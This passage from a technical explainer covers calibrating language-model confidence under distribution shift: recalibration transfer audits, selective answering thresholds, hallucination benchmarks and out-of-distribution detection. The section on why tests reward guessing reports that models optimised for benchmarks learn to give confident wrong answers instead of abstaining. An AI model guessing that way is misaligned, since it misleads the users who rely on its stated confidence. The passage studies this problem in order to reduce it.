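|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 30% | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Temperature scaling | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Platt scaling fits the source dataset better but does much worse on the target dataset. Isotonic regression has a further weakness with small samples, because if the few most confident source answers all happen to be right, it assigns 100% confidence to every later answer in that range.

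More flexible recalibration rules usually work better on data similar to the data they were fitted on. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, compared the rules on three sets of questions, fitting each rule on part of a dataset and testing it on the rest. For agreement confidence, temperature scaling cut a version of ECE from 0.267 to 0.080, isotonic regression to 0.065 and Platt scaling to 0.060.

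More flexible recalibration rules can do worse than simple ones even without a shift. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, compared rules applied to the probability of each token as a model writes. A single temperature gave better confidence estimates for the meaning of answers than either a version of Platt scaling with two numbers for every token in the vocabulary or a network that set a temperature for each position. They argue that the flexible rules use their extra capacity to fit filler words, which are frequent but have little to do with whether an answer is right.

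### An audit of 1,176 transfers

The largest direct test of transfer is *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a September 2026 audit that used 13 language models as graders. Each grader read a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, then wrote a number from 0 to 1 for how correct the answer was. Because the graders were judging other models' answers and could see the reference answer, the level of these confidences is weak evidence of how calibrated models are about their own answers. The confidences can still show how a recalibration rule fitted on one dataset performs on another.

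The questions came from eight domains, including school mathematics, reading comprehension, summarisation and programming, with 40 questions in each. The researchers fitted each rule on 24 questions from one domain and tested it on 24 from another. The main results cover 448 transfers, from testing eight graders with up to 7 billion parameters on all 56 ordered pairs of domains. The other transfers used five stronger graders or answers from a second model.

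The table gives averages over the 448 main transfers. A transfer counts as harmful if the rule gave a higher Brier score on the target than the raw confidences did.

| Rule | Fitted on | Brier score on target | ECE on target | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.414 | 0.393 | – |
| Temperature scaling | One other domain | 0.267 | 0.281 | 13% |
| Isotonic regression | One other domain | 0.336 | 0.349 | 33% |
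| Platt scaling | One other domain | 0.362 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | Seven other domains | 0.251 | 0.271 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 target questions | 0.243 | 0.254 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 target questions | 0.278 | 0.257 | 12% |

Temperature scaling transferred better than the two more flexible rules, although it did worse than both in the tests by Yeh and colleagues. One reason it transferred better here is that Platt scaling sometimes collapsed, as described above. In a fifth of the source fits, Platt scaling's slope was below 0.01, so it gave nearly every answer the same confidence, close to the source accuracy.

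The raw confidences were so poor that almost any method of making them less extreme would have helped. Giving every answer 50% would have scored 0.25, better than any rule fitted on a single other domain. Much of temperature scaling's gain therefore probably came from pulling extreme confidences towards the middle, rather than from learning something about the source domain that was also true of the target.

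The stronger graders had less to correct, and recalibration from another domain worked less well for them. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had a raw Brier score of 0.299. Platt scaling fitted on another domain raised it by 0.018 on average and was harmful in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the score from 0.232 to 0.284. Fitting Platt scaling on 16 target questions instead lowered the score by 0.118 for the four models and by 0.052 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

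The main pattern also held with answers from a second model, where 8% of temperature-scaling transfers and 24% of Platt-scaling transfers were harmful. The rates are uncertain because the transfers reuse the same eight domains and graders. The 95% interval for the main harm rate is 2% to 26% for temperature scaling and 18% to 48% for Platt scaling.

Two corrections that use unlabelled target data did not solve Platt scaling's transfer problems. Density-ratio weighting left Platt scaling's average Brier score unchanged, because a classifier could tell the source and target texts apart almost perfectly. The other correction, which assumes label shift, was harmful in 49% of transfers.

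### Why the accuracy gap can't certify a transfer

A small gap between a model's accuracy on the source and on the target doesn't guarantee that a recalibration rule will transfer. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* gives a simple example, in which a model gives half its answers 25% confidence and half 75%, and is perfectly calibrated on the source. On one target, nothing changes. On another, the answers given 25% confidence are right 75% of the time, and those given 75% are right 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% on all three datasets, so both gaps are zero, but the ECE is 0 on the first target and 0.5 on the second.

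A large gap in accuracy between the fitting and target datasets doesn't prove that the recalibrated model is miscalibrated on the target, because its average confidence may have changed along with its accuracy. Calibration error on the target is at least the difference between accuracy and average confidence there, so the accuracy gap guarantees error only to the extent that average confidence hasn't changed to match.

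In practice the gap was a weak predictor of how much Platt scaling changed the Brier score. The correlation was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and only 0.09 with answers from the second model. The raw confidences' Brier score on 16 labelled target questions predicted the score after recalibration more reliably.

The researchers also turned the bound into a test, which rejects a rule if the bound implies that its calibration error on the target exceeds a chosen limit. Passing the test does not show that the rule is good. With 16 labelled questions, the test never rejected a rule, because the margin of error was larger than any plausible gap. In simulations with 1,024 labels per domain, it detected 13% of the rules with an error above 0.10. Measuring the gap also requires labelled target questions, and the table shows a better way to use 16 of them.

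### Agreement instead of labels

Binary Agreement for Self-consistency Calibration (BASC), a method by Zollo and colleagues, needs no correctness labels. A model writes two replies to each question in the fitting data, and isotonic regression maps each confidence level to how often replies at that level agree with a second reply. One version, BASC-TP, uses confidence based on token probabilities. Another, BASC-L, first trains a small classifier on the model's internal activations to predict agreement, then applies isotonic regression to the classifier's output. After fitting, both versions need only one reply per question.

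They tested both versions with nine reasoning models on mathematics problems and six on questions about science and general knowledge. In the language tests, they fitted the rules on mathematics problems in some languages, such as the Romance languages, and tested them on problems in other languages. The table gives ECE.

| Test | Token probability | BASC-TP | BASC-L | Agreement among 100 replies |
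|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, same dataset | 0.102 | 0.045 | 0.046 | 0.037 |
| Mathematics, other dataset | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 | 0.035 |
| Other questions, same dataset | 0.293 | 0.094 | 0.119 | 0.144 |
| Other questions, other dataset | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Mathematics, other languages | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 0.045 |

On familiar data, BASC-TP had the lowest average ECE of the single-reply methods that use no correctness labels, but when fitted on one of the two mathematics datasets and tested on the other, it did worse than the uncorrected token probabilities. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relationship between token probability and agreement differs between datasets. A large difference in difficulty may also have contributed, because a rule fitted on the easier dataset would tend to set confidence too high on the harder one. Two of the nine models, both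 distilled from DeepSeek-R1, were 30 and 41 points less accurate on the harder dataset.

BASC-L transferred better, though its gain over raw token probabilities in the mathematics transfer was tiny. Both versions helped on the general questions, where raw confidence was far too high on every dataset. Measured agreement among 100 replies barely changed under shift because it uses no fitted rule, but it requires generating 100 replies per question.

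Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Confidence Calibration for Large Language Models*, found that agreement between sampled replies is more reliable for ranking answers than for estimating the probability that each is correct. They sampled 30 replies to each question from Llama 3 8B and used labelled trivia questions to fit Platt scaling to a measure of how similar the replies were. On questions about a passage, this scaling lowered ECE slightly, from 0.110 to 0.095. On TruthfulQA, it raised ECE from 0.239 to 0.324, while scaling fitted on TruthfulQA itself lowered it to 0.151. The reported AUROC also fell a little after transfer. Platt scaling with a positive slope can't cause this because it preserves the ranking of answers, so the figures before and after scaling may come from different test samples.

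Li and colleagues' method trains a network that receives only the similarities between replies, not their text. When they moved it from trivia to questions about a passage, its AUROC was 0.77, the same as when they trained it on those questions, but its ECE was 0.077 instead of 0.013. The network still ranked answers as well and mainly needed its overall confidence level adjusted. A competing classifier that read the questions and answers fell from an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.59.

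### Corrected hedges

Many users see confidence expressed in words like "probably" instead of as a number. Yeh and colleagues correct the numerical confidence with Platt scaling, then look up hedging phrases that convey about the corrected level and have a model rewrite the answer with them. Three language models, used in place of human readers, rate how confident the rewritten answer sounds.

The table shows how much the wording's calibration error fell on average across five models when agreement confidence guided the rewriting. MMLU has exam questions, and SQuAD 2.0 has questions about a passage.

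| Rule fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

Every transfer helped, and the rule from TruthfulQA worked better on MMLU than MMLU's own rule. But the models were overconfident on all three datasets, with agreement confidence exceeding accuracy by 18 points on MMLU and 33 on the other two, so any correction that lowered confidence would move it in the right direction. The study did not test transfer to a dataset where confidence was already accurate or too low, which is where the rule with T = 2 did harm.

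### A few labels from the target

The benefit of having labels from the target dataset can easily be mistaken for transfer, as a Polish safety classifier shows. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, trained a small model to flag five kinds of harmful text, then tested it on 520 prompts written to elicit harmful replies. The classifier gave texts about crime that it should have flagged an average probability of 83% on its original data, but only 19% on the new prompts. It still ranked texts well for most categories, so the main problem was underconfidence.

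Górski and colleagues measured success by F1 averaged over the categories. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into a score from 0 to 1. Platt scaling and isotonic regression fitted on the home data raised F1 only from 0.178 to about 0.22. For a later version of the classifier, temperatures and decision thresholds raised F1 from 0.493 to 0.699. The report says that this temperature scaling "does transfer", but they fitted those temperatures and thresholds on 172 of the new prompts. When they refitted the same classifier on home data, it scored 0.496 on the new prompts, about the same as the 0.493 it scored with no correction.

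The result therefore shows the value of target labels. It is weak evidence about temperature scaling itself, because new thresholds alone raised F1 to 0.603. Scaling preserves the order of texts within a category, so any threshold after scaling has an equivalent before it. F1 probably rose further with scaling because the coarse threshold search had missed good values among the very low unscaled probabilities. Scaling improved the classifier's Brier score but not its ECE.

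The target sample also has to resemble the texts the classifier will be used on. About 97% of the new prompts concerned crime, and the thresholds fitted on them flagged crime in every safe text. The thresholds fitted on the original data, which included safe texts, wrongly flagged 5.5% of safe texts.

The number of labels needed depends on how wrong the model's confidence is. If a model is right 75% of the time, an accuracy estimate from 16 answers has a standard error of about 11 points. Sixteen labels were enough for the weak graders in the audit, whose confidence was off by much more than that, but they are too few to correct an error of 5 points. About 200 labels would reduce the standard error to 3 points. A small sample may also contain no mistakes if the model is very accurate. A model that is right 95% of the time has a 44% chance of getting all 16 answers right, and fitting T to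 answers with no mistakes drives it to zero unless the developer sets a minimum.

A developer who has no labels from the target domain can fit the recalibration on pooled data from several other domains. In the audit, a temperature fitted on seven other domains gave a slightly lower average Brier score than one fitted on a single domain, but it was harmful about as often. It also used seven times as many labels, so the gain may come from the amount of data rather than its variety. Pooling fails when the target differs from all the sources, or when the sources err in opposite directions and their errors cancel out in the fit.

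A recalibration rule can depend on the question as well as the confidence. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar corrected each confidence by the average error on similar training questions, which reduced both overconfidence and underconfidence in the regions they had found. But they tested this on held-out questions from the same datasets. A question from a new field may have no similar questions in the training data, or the model's error on those questions may differ from its error on the new one.

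### Keeping the ranking and refitting the level

If a shift has changed the level of confidence but not the ranking, a developer needs only one number from the target dataset to recalibrate, such as the model's accuracy there. Platt scaling with a fixed slope can then shift every confidence by the same amount in log-odds until the average confidence equals that accuracy.

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 50 answers on the target dataset and 60% to another 50, for an average of 75%, but a labelled sample shows that only 55% are right. Multiplying the odds of every answer by about 0.35 lowers 90% to 76% and 60% to 34%, which brings the average down to 55%. Whether this improves calibration depends on how accurate the answers are at each confidence level.

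| | Right at 90% | Right at 60% | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking survives | 76% | 34% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Ranking is lost | 55% | 55% | 0.20 | 0.21 |

In the second case, the average is right but the individual confidences are slightly worse than before. The only calibrated choice based on these confidences is to give every answer 55%. More labels would make that figure more precise but would not restore the ranking. Models whose confidence ranks specialist medical answers no better than chance are in this situation.

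On SQuAD 2.0, the confidence conveyed by the models' original hedges had an AUROC of 0.50. Adjusting that confidence with Platt scaling and rewriting the hedges to match cut calibration error by 43%, but the AUROC afterwards was 0.49. The new wording gave readers a better idea of how often the models were right overall, but didn't help them decide which answers to believe.

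## Deciding when to answer and when to abstain

In selective answering, a system answers a question only when its confidence passes a threshold. Otherwise it abstains, by replying "I don't know" or passing the question to a person. Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate (the share of questions the system answers) and usually lowers the error rate among those answers. Many papers call the answer rate "coverage", which has a different meaning in conformal prediction.

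Suppose a model answers 100 source questions. It gets 38 of 40 right at 95% confidence, 28 of 40 at 70%, and 6 of 20 at 30%. On 100 target questions, it gives the same number of answers at each confidence level, but gets only 28, 16 and 2 right.

| Answer if confidence is at least | Answer rate | Error rate on source | Error rate on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 5% | 30% |
| 60% | 80% | 17.5% | 45% |
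| 0% | 100% | 28% | 54% |

A developer who chose the 90% threshold to keep the error rate at 5% gets a 30% error rate on the target data. More confident answers are still more often right, though, so an editor with time to check 60 of the 100 answers should leave the 40 most confident ones unchecked. The editor needs only the confidence ranking to find those 40, but can't tell from it how many of them are wrong.

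The best threshold depends on what a mistake costs. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and abstaining earns 0, then an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − k(1 − p)

which is positive when p is above k/(1 + k). The threshold is 50% for k = 1, 75% for k = 3 and 90% for k = 9. If abstaining also costs 2 points, because somebody has to answer the question instead, the threshold for k = 9 falls to 70%.

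This calculation requires calibrated confidence. With k = 9, the 40 most confident answers earn 0.5 points each on the source but lose 2 points each on the target.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions together

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested selective answering on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions. They trained BERT on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Half the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets, including news and trivia. The model got 81% of the SQuAD questions right and between 18% and 48% of the others, depending on the dataset.

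The same raw probability corresponded to different accuracy in the two halves. At 60%, answers were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% elsewhere, so any single threshold accepted too many unfamiliar answers or rejected too many familiar ones. Raw probabilities ranked answers adequately within each group but not across the mixture. When the test questions were all familiar or all unfamiliar, raw probabilities worked about as well as the more elaborate method described next.

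Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to predict whether BERT's answer was right. It used the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. They trained one version on SQuAD alone and another on equal numbers of SQuAD questions and questions from a third dataset that was not in the test. The table gives average answer rates over all 20 pairings of the other datasets.

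| Source of confidence | Answer rate at 80% accuracy | Answer rate at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 48% | 21% |
| Raw probability, BERT also trained on the third dataset | 52% | 23% |
| Error predictor, SQuAD only | 54% | 27% |
| Error predictor, SQuAD and the third dataset | 56% | 29% |
| Perfect ranking | 75% | 67% |

Training the classifier on unfamiliar data probably helped because it included cases where BERT was fairly confident and often wrong, so the classifier could learn features that such cases share. One of these features was passage length, which differs between datasets, and a longer passage contains more possible wrong answers. Removing this feature lowered the share of questions answered at 80% accuracy from 56% to 52%.

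The third dataset helped most when it resembled the unfamiliar half of the test. The benefit was largest when one of two datasets built from web search snippets was the third dataset and the other was in the test. None of the datasets helped much with HotpotQA's multi-step questions.

However, the predictor trained only on SQuAD already provided more than 5 of the 8 points between raw probability and the best predictor, so most of the gain did not come from unfamiliar data. Like the figures from Rodriguez and Rohrbach, these answer rates depend on thresholds chosen using the correct test answers, so they measure only how well each method ranks its answers.

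Kamath and colleagues also found that abstaining from likely mistakes is a different skill from noticing that a question has no answer. Retraining BERT on a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions hardly improved selective answering. Low confidence could not identify the unanswerable questions either. The error predictor scored 54.0% on this task, compared with 48.9% for always making the most common choice. The unanswerable questions look much like ordinary SQuAD questions, so little about them would lower a model's confidence.

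### Which confidence to use

The source of confidence scores that works best on familiar data may not work best after a shift. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two models, BERT and Qwen2.5-0.5B, to find the names of people, organisations and places in about 1,000 sentences from American financial filings. They tested both on about 300 sentences each from filings, financial news and general tweets. BERT labels each word, while Qwen2.5-0.5B writes out a list of names. The table gives the AUROC for telling correct names from incorrect ones.

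| Confidence | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, probability of its labels | 0.922 | 0.633 | 0.615 |
| Qwen, probability of the whole output | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 |
| Qwen, probability of the name only | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| Qwen, agreement among five samples | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 |

Qwen's list has a fixed format, so most of its tokens are brackets and field labels, and Qwen gives these a probability near 1 on any kind of text. On tweets, the average token probability of the whole output stayed above 0.9 even when the names were wrong. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the formatting tokens hide the model's uncertainty, and that averaging over only the tokens in the name reveals it.

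They conclude that the weaker model, Qwen, gave the more useful confidence under shift. Its confidence did rank its answers better than BERT's did, but Qwen was still not the better system. On news, 31% of the names Qwen extracted were correct, rising to 41% after it dropped the 40% with the lowest confidence. BERT achieved 39% without dropping any, although the two models' scoring rules differed slightly.

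BERT's calibration also held up better than its ranking. Its ECE was 0.102 on filings, 0.071 on news and 0.074 on tweets, so its average confidence must have fallen roughly in line with its accuracy. Qwen's name probability ranked names better after the shift but had an ECE of about 0.4. Agreement confidence was the best compromise for Qwen, with an ECE of 0.10 to 0.12 on all three kinds of text, but accuracy on news and tweets dropped in the highest band of agreement. On tweets, Qwen often picked the same prominent capitalised words in all five samples.

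Abstention helped less as the text became less familiar. On filings, accepting only the 40% of sentences with the highest name probability cut the share with a mistake from 34% to below 2%. On news, that share fell from 59% to between 15% and 25%, but only when few sentences were accepted. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained a mistake, and no measure identified a large group of reliable sentences. Zheng and colleagues recommend screening out very unfamiliar text before applying a threshold, but did not build a screen.

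### Setting a threshold for a target error rate

Some methods use labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a target. The simplest uses the lowest threshold that meets the target on those examples, but this favours thresholds that pass by luck. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) reports that, with this method, the error rate exceeded a 15% target in 61% to 72% of random splits of the data.

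Their own method sorts the labelled answers from most to least confident and keeps a running total, subtracting 0.15 for each right answer and adding 0.85 for each wrong one. Whenever the total is zero or below, the error rate so far is at most 15%. It sets the threshold at the last answer before the total first rises above about −0.85, which leaves a margin for chance.

A model that followed this rule literally would usually answer nothing. One right answer brings the total only to −0.15, which is above the limit, so at least six right answers would have to tie for the highest confidence. Lin and Dong probably applied the rule differently in their experiments, which makes their results harder to check.

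One study tested a method that sets a threshold for when a model should answer, with a target error rate of 15%. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, answered 46% of questions about a passage and got 14.3% of those wrong. On medical exam questions, they answered 59% and got 13.8% of those wrong. The error rate exceeded the target in 13% of the data splits for the passage questions and 8% for the medical questions. At a target of 5%, the method often found no acceptable threshold because the models gave too few sufficiently reliable answers.

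The guarantee assumes that the labelled examples and later questions come from the same distribution, and Lin and Dong leave distribution shift to future work. A shift can weaken this guarantee more than it weakens conformal coverage. Suppose a system answers 500 of 1,000 questions and gets 75 wrong, an error rate of 15%. If 100 of the questions it answered correctly are replaced by ones it answers confidently but wrongly, its error rate rises to 35% (175 of 500).

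Replacing a tenth of the questions can lower conformal coverage by at most 10 percentage points, but here it added 20 points to the error rate. In general, for a total variation distance d and a source answer rate r,

error rate on the target ≤ error rate on the source + d / r

For a system that answers only 20% of questions, the same shift could therefore raise the error rate by 50 points. Most shifts do less harm. In tests by Du and colleagues, for example, a threshold that gave a 5% error rate in English gave 10% in Tamil.

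### How often current models guess

Chatbots can also abstain without an explicit threshold, by replying that they don't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures this with 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, such as law, health and software. Models have no access to search and are told to answer only if confident. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and a partly right answer or an abstention earns 0. Answering therefore raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%.

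The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

This is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined to answer. It mostly measures the model's willingness to guess and is not a measure of calibration error. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might be 60% confident on 50 questions and 20% confident on another 50.

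| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| The 50 at 60% confidence | 30 | 20 | +10 | 29% |
| All 100 | 40 | 60 | −20 | 100% |

The confidence is the same in every row and has zero calibration error. The policy with the best net score doesn't have the lowest hallucination rate.

The hallucination rate also differs from the share of answers that are wrong. At the benchmark's launch, the rate was 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 81% for GPT-5 at high effort. But Haiku got only 16% of all questions right, compared with 39% for GPT-5. Leaving out partly right answers, about 42% of Haiku's answers and about 44% of GPT-5's were right.

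The October 2026 revision of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%. The small LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%, which is possible because a model can get a low rate just by often declining to answer.

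Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate was therefore high, at about 57% of the questions it didn't get right, but those were only 21% of the total. Counting only right and wrong answers, about 87% were right.

Newer models can guess less often without losing accuracy. On the earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, and GPT-6 Astra was no less accurate.

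### Why tests reward guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which is the case k = 0 in the formula above, so the threshold is zero. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers who optimise models for such tests teach them to guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

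"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that pretraining itself produces wrong answers about rare facts. For a simplified setting where facts follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays, the paper proves that a calibrated pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. "Calibrated" here refers to the probabilities the model assigns to pieces of text, not to its confidence in answers. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid these errors by abstaining, but tests that give no credit for abstaining discourage it.

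Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but the formula gives 3.) Evaluators could ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model abstains more as the threshold rises and whether its answers are accurate enough at each one. This would test whether the model acts on calibrated confidence without asking it to state its confidence as a number.

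The incentive is real, but Kalai and colleagues do not test how much of the guessing it causes. Models from developers who face many of the same benchmarks have hallucination rates from 4% to more than 50%, so other training choices must matter too. A penalty also suits some tasks better than others. In its *AA-Omniscience* (2025) launch article, Artificial Analysis accepts the argument for a penalty on factual questions but notes that in programming, an attempt can be useful even if it might fail. A programmer who can run tests loses little from a failed attempt, so a low threshold for answering makes sense.

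Some mainstream scoring has begun to give credit for abstaining. Artificial Analysis' overall index of model ability gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. For a model that gets half the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 30%, guessing on one more question instead of abstaining raises the index only if the guess is more than about 59% likely to be right. Most of the index still gives no credit for abstaining.

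Better scoring also can't make a model's confidence accurate on subjects the tests leave out. A model may learn to apply a 75% threshold correctly on the test questions. If it is 75% confident but only 50% accurate in a new field, it will keep answering there and lose an average of 1 point per answer.

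## Detecting unfamiliar inputs directly

A developer can check whether a question is unlike the source data and withhold the answer if it is, instead of relying on the model's confidence. This is called out-of-distribution detection. A detector scores how unusual each input is and flags any whose score passes a threshold.

An unusual input doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, and a familiar one doesn't always lead to a right answer.

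| Input | Answer | Example | Result with a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | A model gives Honolulu as Barack Obama's birthplace | The user gets a right answer |
| Familiar | Wrong | A model gives Chicago, with high confidence | The user gets a confident mistake |
| Unfamiliar | Right | A translation model does well on legal texts from outside its training data | The user loses a good translation |
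| Unfamiliar | Wrong | A model guesses the birthplace of somebody it has no information about | The user avoids a mistake |

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 72 of the 80 familiar ones and 10 of the 20 unfamiliar ones right. A detector that rejects all the unfamiliar questions and no others lowers the error rate on the remaining questions from 18% to 10%, but it discards 10 right answers and keeps 8 of the 18 wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1 for telling unfamiliar questions from familiar ones, but only 0.72 for telling wrong answers from right ones.

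*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, justifies detection by saying that a model can't make correct predictions outside its training set. That is true of a classifier that must label a picture of an aeroplane as either a cat or a dog. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) calls this a semantic shift, because the right label is new. Under a non-semantic shift, only the subject area or style changes, and the model may still be right.

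### Distance from the source data

As a model processes a text, it computes a list of numbers, or vector, for each token. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, averaged the last layer's vectors to get one vector z per text. They fitted a multidimensional bell curve to the vectors of source texts, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and measured how far a new text lies from it with the Mahalanobis distance:

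MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The matrix Σ describes how much source texts vary in each direction, so the distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where they vary little. Suppose two directions are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A text 3 units from the mean in the first direction has a distance of 9, while a text 10 units from the mean in the second has a distance of 1. In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) found that this distance separated safe from toxic texts with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for straight-line distance.

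Ren and colleagues also subtracted the distance to a second bell curve, fitted to a broad range of text:

RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

A high relative distance means the text is closer to general text than to the source data. They tested the measure on a summarisation model trained on BBC News articles. When given CNN articles, the model often wrote "All images are copyrighted" as its summary. The relative distance of its summaries separated CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones with an AUROC of 0.958, and chat dialogues from BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.998.

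Averaging a text's token vectors can hide what makes the text unusual. If source texts have two tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and new texts have tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both average to (0, 0). *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) replaces the plain average with learned weights for the tokens. At a threshold that accepts 95% of source texts, it accepted 4.7% of unfamiliar texts in summarisation, compared with 27.8% for the best earlier method. In translation, where the inputs are single sentences and differ less between datasets, the share fell only from 77.1% to 70.4%.

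### Why low probability alone misleads

A simpler detector that flags any text to which the model assigns a low probability would be heavily affected by length, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Ten tokens at 10% each give 10⁻¹⁰, while 100 tokens at 50% each give about 10⁻³⁰, even though each token in the longer text was easier to predict.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, used newsgroup posts as familiar text and sentences from film reviews as unfamiliar text. Detection based on Llama 2 7B's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.008, which means it almost always ranked the posts as less familiar than the sentences. The posts were much longer and therefore less probable.

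Perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, corrects for length but can still be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. In tests by Ren and colleagues, summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles tended to have lower perplexity than summaries of BBC articles, although the model had trained on the BBC ones.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give a more general reason. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is new are proportional to

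p(x | new) / p(x | source)

and a low p(x | source) doesn't determine this ratio. Suppose source inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and new inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two kinds are equally common. Inputs at −2 and 2 are equally improbable under the source distribution, but the input at 2 has an 88% chance of being new and the one at −2 has a 0.2% chance.

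Nobody knows p(x | new) in practice, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it with a base model, which represents language in general. A copy of the model fine-tuned on the source data represents the source:

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

A high ratio suggests that the text is unlike the fine-tuning data. Both models score the same text, so the effect of its length largely cancels out. On the newsgroup test, using the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.008 to 1.000.

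The ratio works less well when the unfamiliar text is not ordinary language. For spam text messages, which often contain deliberate misspellings, the ratio's AUROC was 0.866, compared with 0.960 for probability alone.

### Tests on Llama models

Most detectors do well when the unfamiliar text looks very different from the source. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters before any fine-tuning. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of at least 0.99 when the unfamiliar texts came from other tasks. When the familiar and unfamiliar texts were different types of banking request, such as transfers and balance enquiries, its AUROC was 0.896 for the smallest model and 0.951 for the largest. The probability of the model's top label had lower AUROCs, at 0.720 and 0.823.

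The near-perfect results may come from differences in vocabulary or length alone. The banking test is closer to ordinary use, where a user may ask about an unfamiliar subject in familiar language.

Short questions also contain little information for a detector to use. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate general reading questions from mathematics problems using a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for mathematics. The likelihood ratio of the question alone had an AUROC of 0.214. This rose to 0.739 when they had the model answer first and used the likelihood ratio of the answer given the question. The model often gave strange answers to unfamiliar questions. For example, when asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, it did some arithmetic and answered "30".

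The best version of the ratio varied between models. For a legal model, the ratio for the answer given the question had an AUROC of 0.392 on the same reading questions, while the ratio for the answer alone reached 0.908. A developer would need some examples of unfamiliar questions to choose between the two versions.

### Choosing the reference data

Distance-based detectors need a set of familiar texts to compare inputs against. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) rules out using the training data for this because it is often private and too large.

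Ganguly and colleagues instead used about 40,000 ordinary prompts from three public collections. A flag therefore means a prompt is unlike those collections, not that its subject is missing from the model's training data. The likelihood ratio has a similar limit because it compares a text with the fine-tuning data rather than with everything the model has learned.

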